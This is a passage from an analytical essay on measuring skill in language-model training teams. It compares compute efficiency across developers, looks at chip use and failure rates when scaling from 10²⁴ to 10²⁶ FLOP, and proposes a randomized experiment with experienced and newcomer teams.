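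Nezhurina and colleagues come close to an experiment on differences between teams, because they trained on the same public text as Hugging Face. Both groups trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, Hugging Face on 350 billion tokens and Nezhurina's team on 300 billion. The table gives the average score on 11 tests.

| Training text | Hugging Face | Nezhurina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| C4, an older set of web pages | 50.6 | 54.8 |
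| FineWeb-Edu, filtered for educational value | 54.1 | 56.7 |

Using C4, the researchers scored 4.2 points higher than Hugging Face did on the same dataset, with 14 per cent less compute. Hugging Face gained 3.5 points by switching from C4 to the better dataset. How a team trains can therefore matter as much as which of two well-known datasets it chooses.

This advantage did not necessarily come from tacit know-how. The researchers had tuned their procedure on both datasets with a smaller model, and they published the settings, code and logs, so others can repeat it. Hugging Face may also have cared more about comparing datasets than about getting the best score. The researchers did even better with better data. A model of the same size, trained on a trillion tokens of a public Nvidia dataset, matched Hugging Face's SmolLM2 with about an eleventh of the compute. A mostly academic group can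 evidently be very efficient at this size if it tunes carefully and picks good public data.

OpenEuroLLM also aims to share its tools, recipes and intermediate results. If it does this for its 32-billion-parameter model, a team without that experience could try to repeat a much harder run.

### Chip use and failed runs

An experienced team should lose less time to idle chips and abandon fewer runs. These signs can support a claim that the team is learning, although idle time does not affect efficiency under the parameter rule.

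SK Telecom's two models show why chip use is hard to compare. By the parameter rule, the company used about 23 per cent of its chips' 16-bit speed for A.X K2, within the earlier estimate of 21 to 31 per cent for A.X K1. But the company had moved to a newer kind of chip, so its engineers could have become more skilled while facing a harder job.

The machine stays the same within a single run, so the Swiss engineers' success in finding and fixing faults until their speeds became steady is direct evidence of learning. The evidence would be stronger if they began their next large run on the same machine without losing that time again. Few teams publish how many runs they abandoned or how long each fault took to find, though both are in their logs.

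### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP

Even a sound judgement of a team's skill may hold only at the compute scale where the team has worked. National teams have mostly trained models with around 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest known runs have used more than 10²⁶.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 40,000 chips at the speed of those that trained Apertus, nearly ten times as many as the Swiss team had. If a run on 4,096 chips fails every three hours, and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the larger run would fail about every 19 minutes. The Swiss team saved its model every 24 minutes, so on the same schedule the larger run would usually crash before the next save. Engineers at that scale need ways to save faster or keep training when machines break, and a smaller run gives them little practice at either.

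Training choices can also work at one size and not another. Nezhurina and colleagues compared nine datasets at four model sizes. The dataset MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom for the smallest model but level with FineWeb-Edu for the largest, which had only 13 times as many parameters. The conventional web datasets kept broadly the same order across sizes. The Swiss recipe nearly matched Llama at 8 billion parameters but fell well behind at 70 billion.

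Developers' records suggest that some skill carries over between smaller and larger models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives usable separate estimates for five developers' models above and below the median compute. (Alibaba is left out because its estimate for smaller models looks like a misprint.) Microsoft ranks first and Meta last in both groups, but the order of Google, DeepSeek and 01.AI changes. The gap between Microsoft and Meta shrinks from about 37-fold for smaller models to about 10-fold for larger ones. Errors in the compute figures for mixture-of-experts models could account for some of these changes.

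The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. A team that does well at 10²⁴ FLOP may meet new problems at 10²⁶, but a team that struggles at the smaller scale will probably not do better at the larger one, because it will need most of the same skills and more. Analysts can also limit a claim to runs perhaps ten times as large as those a team has completed. Even that limit may be too loose, given what happened between the two Swiss models.

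### When waste is a sensible choice

The leading companies may be inefficient on purpose. If a company has plenty of chips and little time, it can use more compute instead of spending months looking for a better recipe.

This could make sense in the earlier example, where a leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Doubling efficiency would be worth a little over three months of progress, so a company that needed six months to find the improvement would do better to train immediately with more chips. Syverson describes a similar argument about factories. A new method often disrupts production at first, so a company with high profits and weak competition has less reason to adopt it.

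If this is right, a national team could match a leading company's efficiency without being equally skilled, because the company was not trying as hard to save compute. Falling short would be stronger evidence of a difference in skill, since the national team would be less efficient than even a wasteful rival. It is therefore best to judge skill by comparing the team with developers who had to use compute sparingly. Chinese open-weight developers are the obvious group, and their compute is also easier to estimate.

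There is reason to doubt that the leaders are very wasteful, since they compete hard with each other and can use chips saved on training to serve customers or run experiments. Meta is among the largest buyers of AI chips and still spent nine months improving its pre-training. But its tenfold gain over Maverick suggests that a rich company can go without large savings for a while, whether by choice or not. Internal records of which improvements a company knew about but postponed would help show whether the delay was deliberate.

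### An experiment with equal data and compute

Public releases will probably never be enough to separate these explanations completely, because teams choose their own data, budgets and goals. An experiment could hold all three constant across teams.

An experiment might have 24 teams of the same size. Eight would consist of people who had trained several large models, and sixteen of competent engineers who had trained none. Before the experiment began, the experienced teams would write down everything they thought a newcomer should know. All the newcomer teams would get this manual, and eight of them, chosen at random, would also get an experienced adviser. Bloom and his colleagues used a similar design when they gave management consulting to randomly chosen Indian firms.

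All the teams would use the same text, chips and AI assistants, and would work through three stages. The figures are per team.

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | What the team may decide | What the stage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed recipe | 10²² | Only how to carry it out | Whether the written recipe is complete |
| Design a recipe | 3 × 10²² for experiments, then three final runs of 10²² | Model design, settings and the selection and order of the text | Judgement when experiments are limited |
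| Scale up | One run of 10²³ | The same, without a trial at this size | Whether skill carries over to a larger model |

Nezhurina and colleagues' reference procedure could supply the first stage, since training their largest model on a trillion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. In the second stage, each team would repeat its final run with the text in a different random order to show how much results vary by chance. The organisers would choose the tests after training, so that no team could prepare for them. They would also record every failed run, chip use and the reasons for each major decision.

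If the newcomers with only the manual matched the experienced teams throughout, the know-how would be codified, at least at this scale. If they fell behind and those with advisers did not, the advisers must have supplied something the manual lacked, though its writers might have just forgotten to include it. To check, the organisers could ask the advisers what they had said, add it to the manual and give the new version to another group of newcomers. Any advantage that survived several such revisions would be a good candidate for tacit skill.

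The experiment would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute for A.X K1. At the speed of the Swiss chips, that is 3.5 million GPU-hours, about a third of OpenEuroLLM's grant. If equally experienced teams typically differed by a factor of 1.6, the comparison between two groups of eight would be uncertain by about the same factor, so a twofold effect of experience should be detectable. If the teams varied as much as published models do, the uncertainty would be about fourfold. Equal data and careful accounting should keep the variation well below that of published models.

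The choice of AI assistants could change the result. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the experimental taste of the best AI models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so newcomers with a recent model might need much less experience of their own. Running the experiment both with and without AI assistants would show how much less, but would require twice as many teams.
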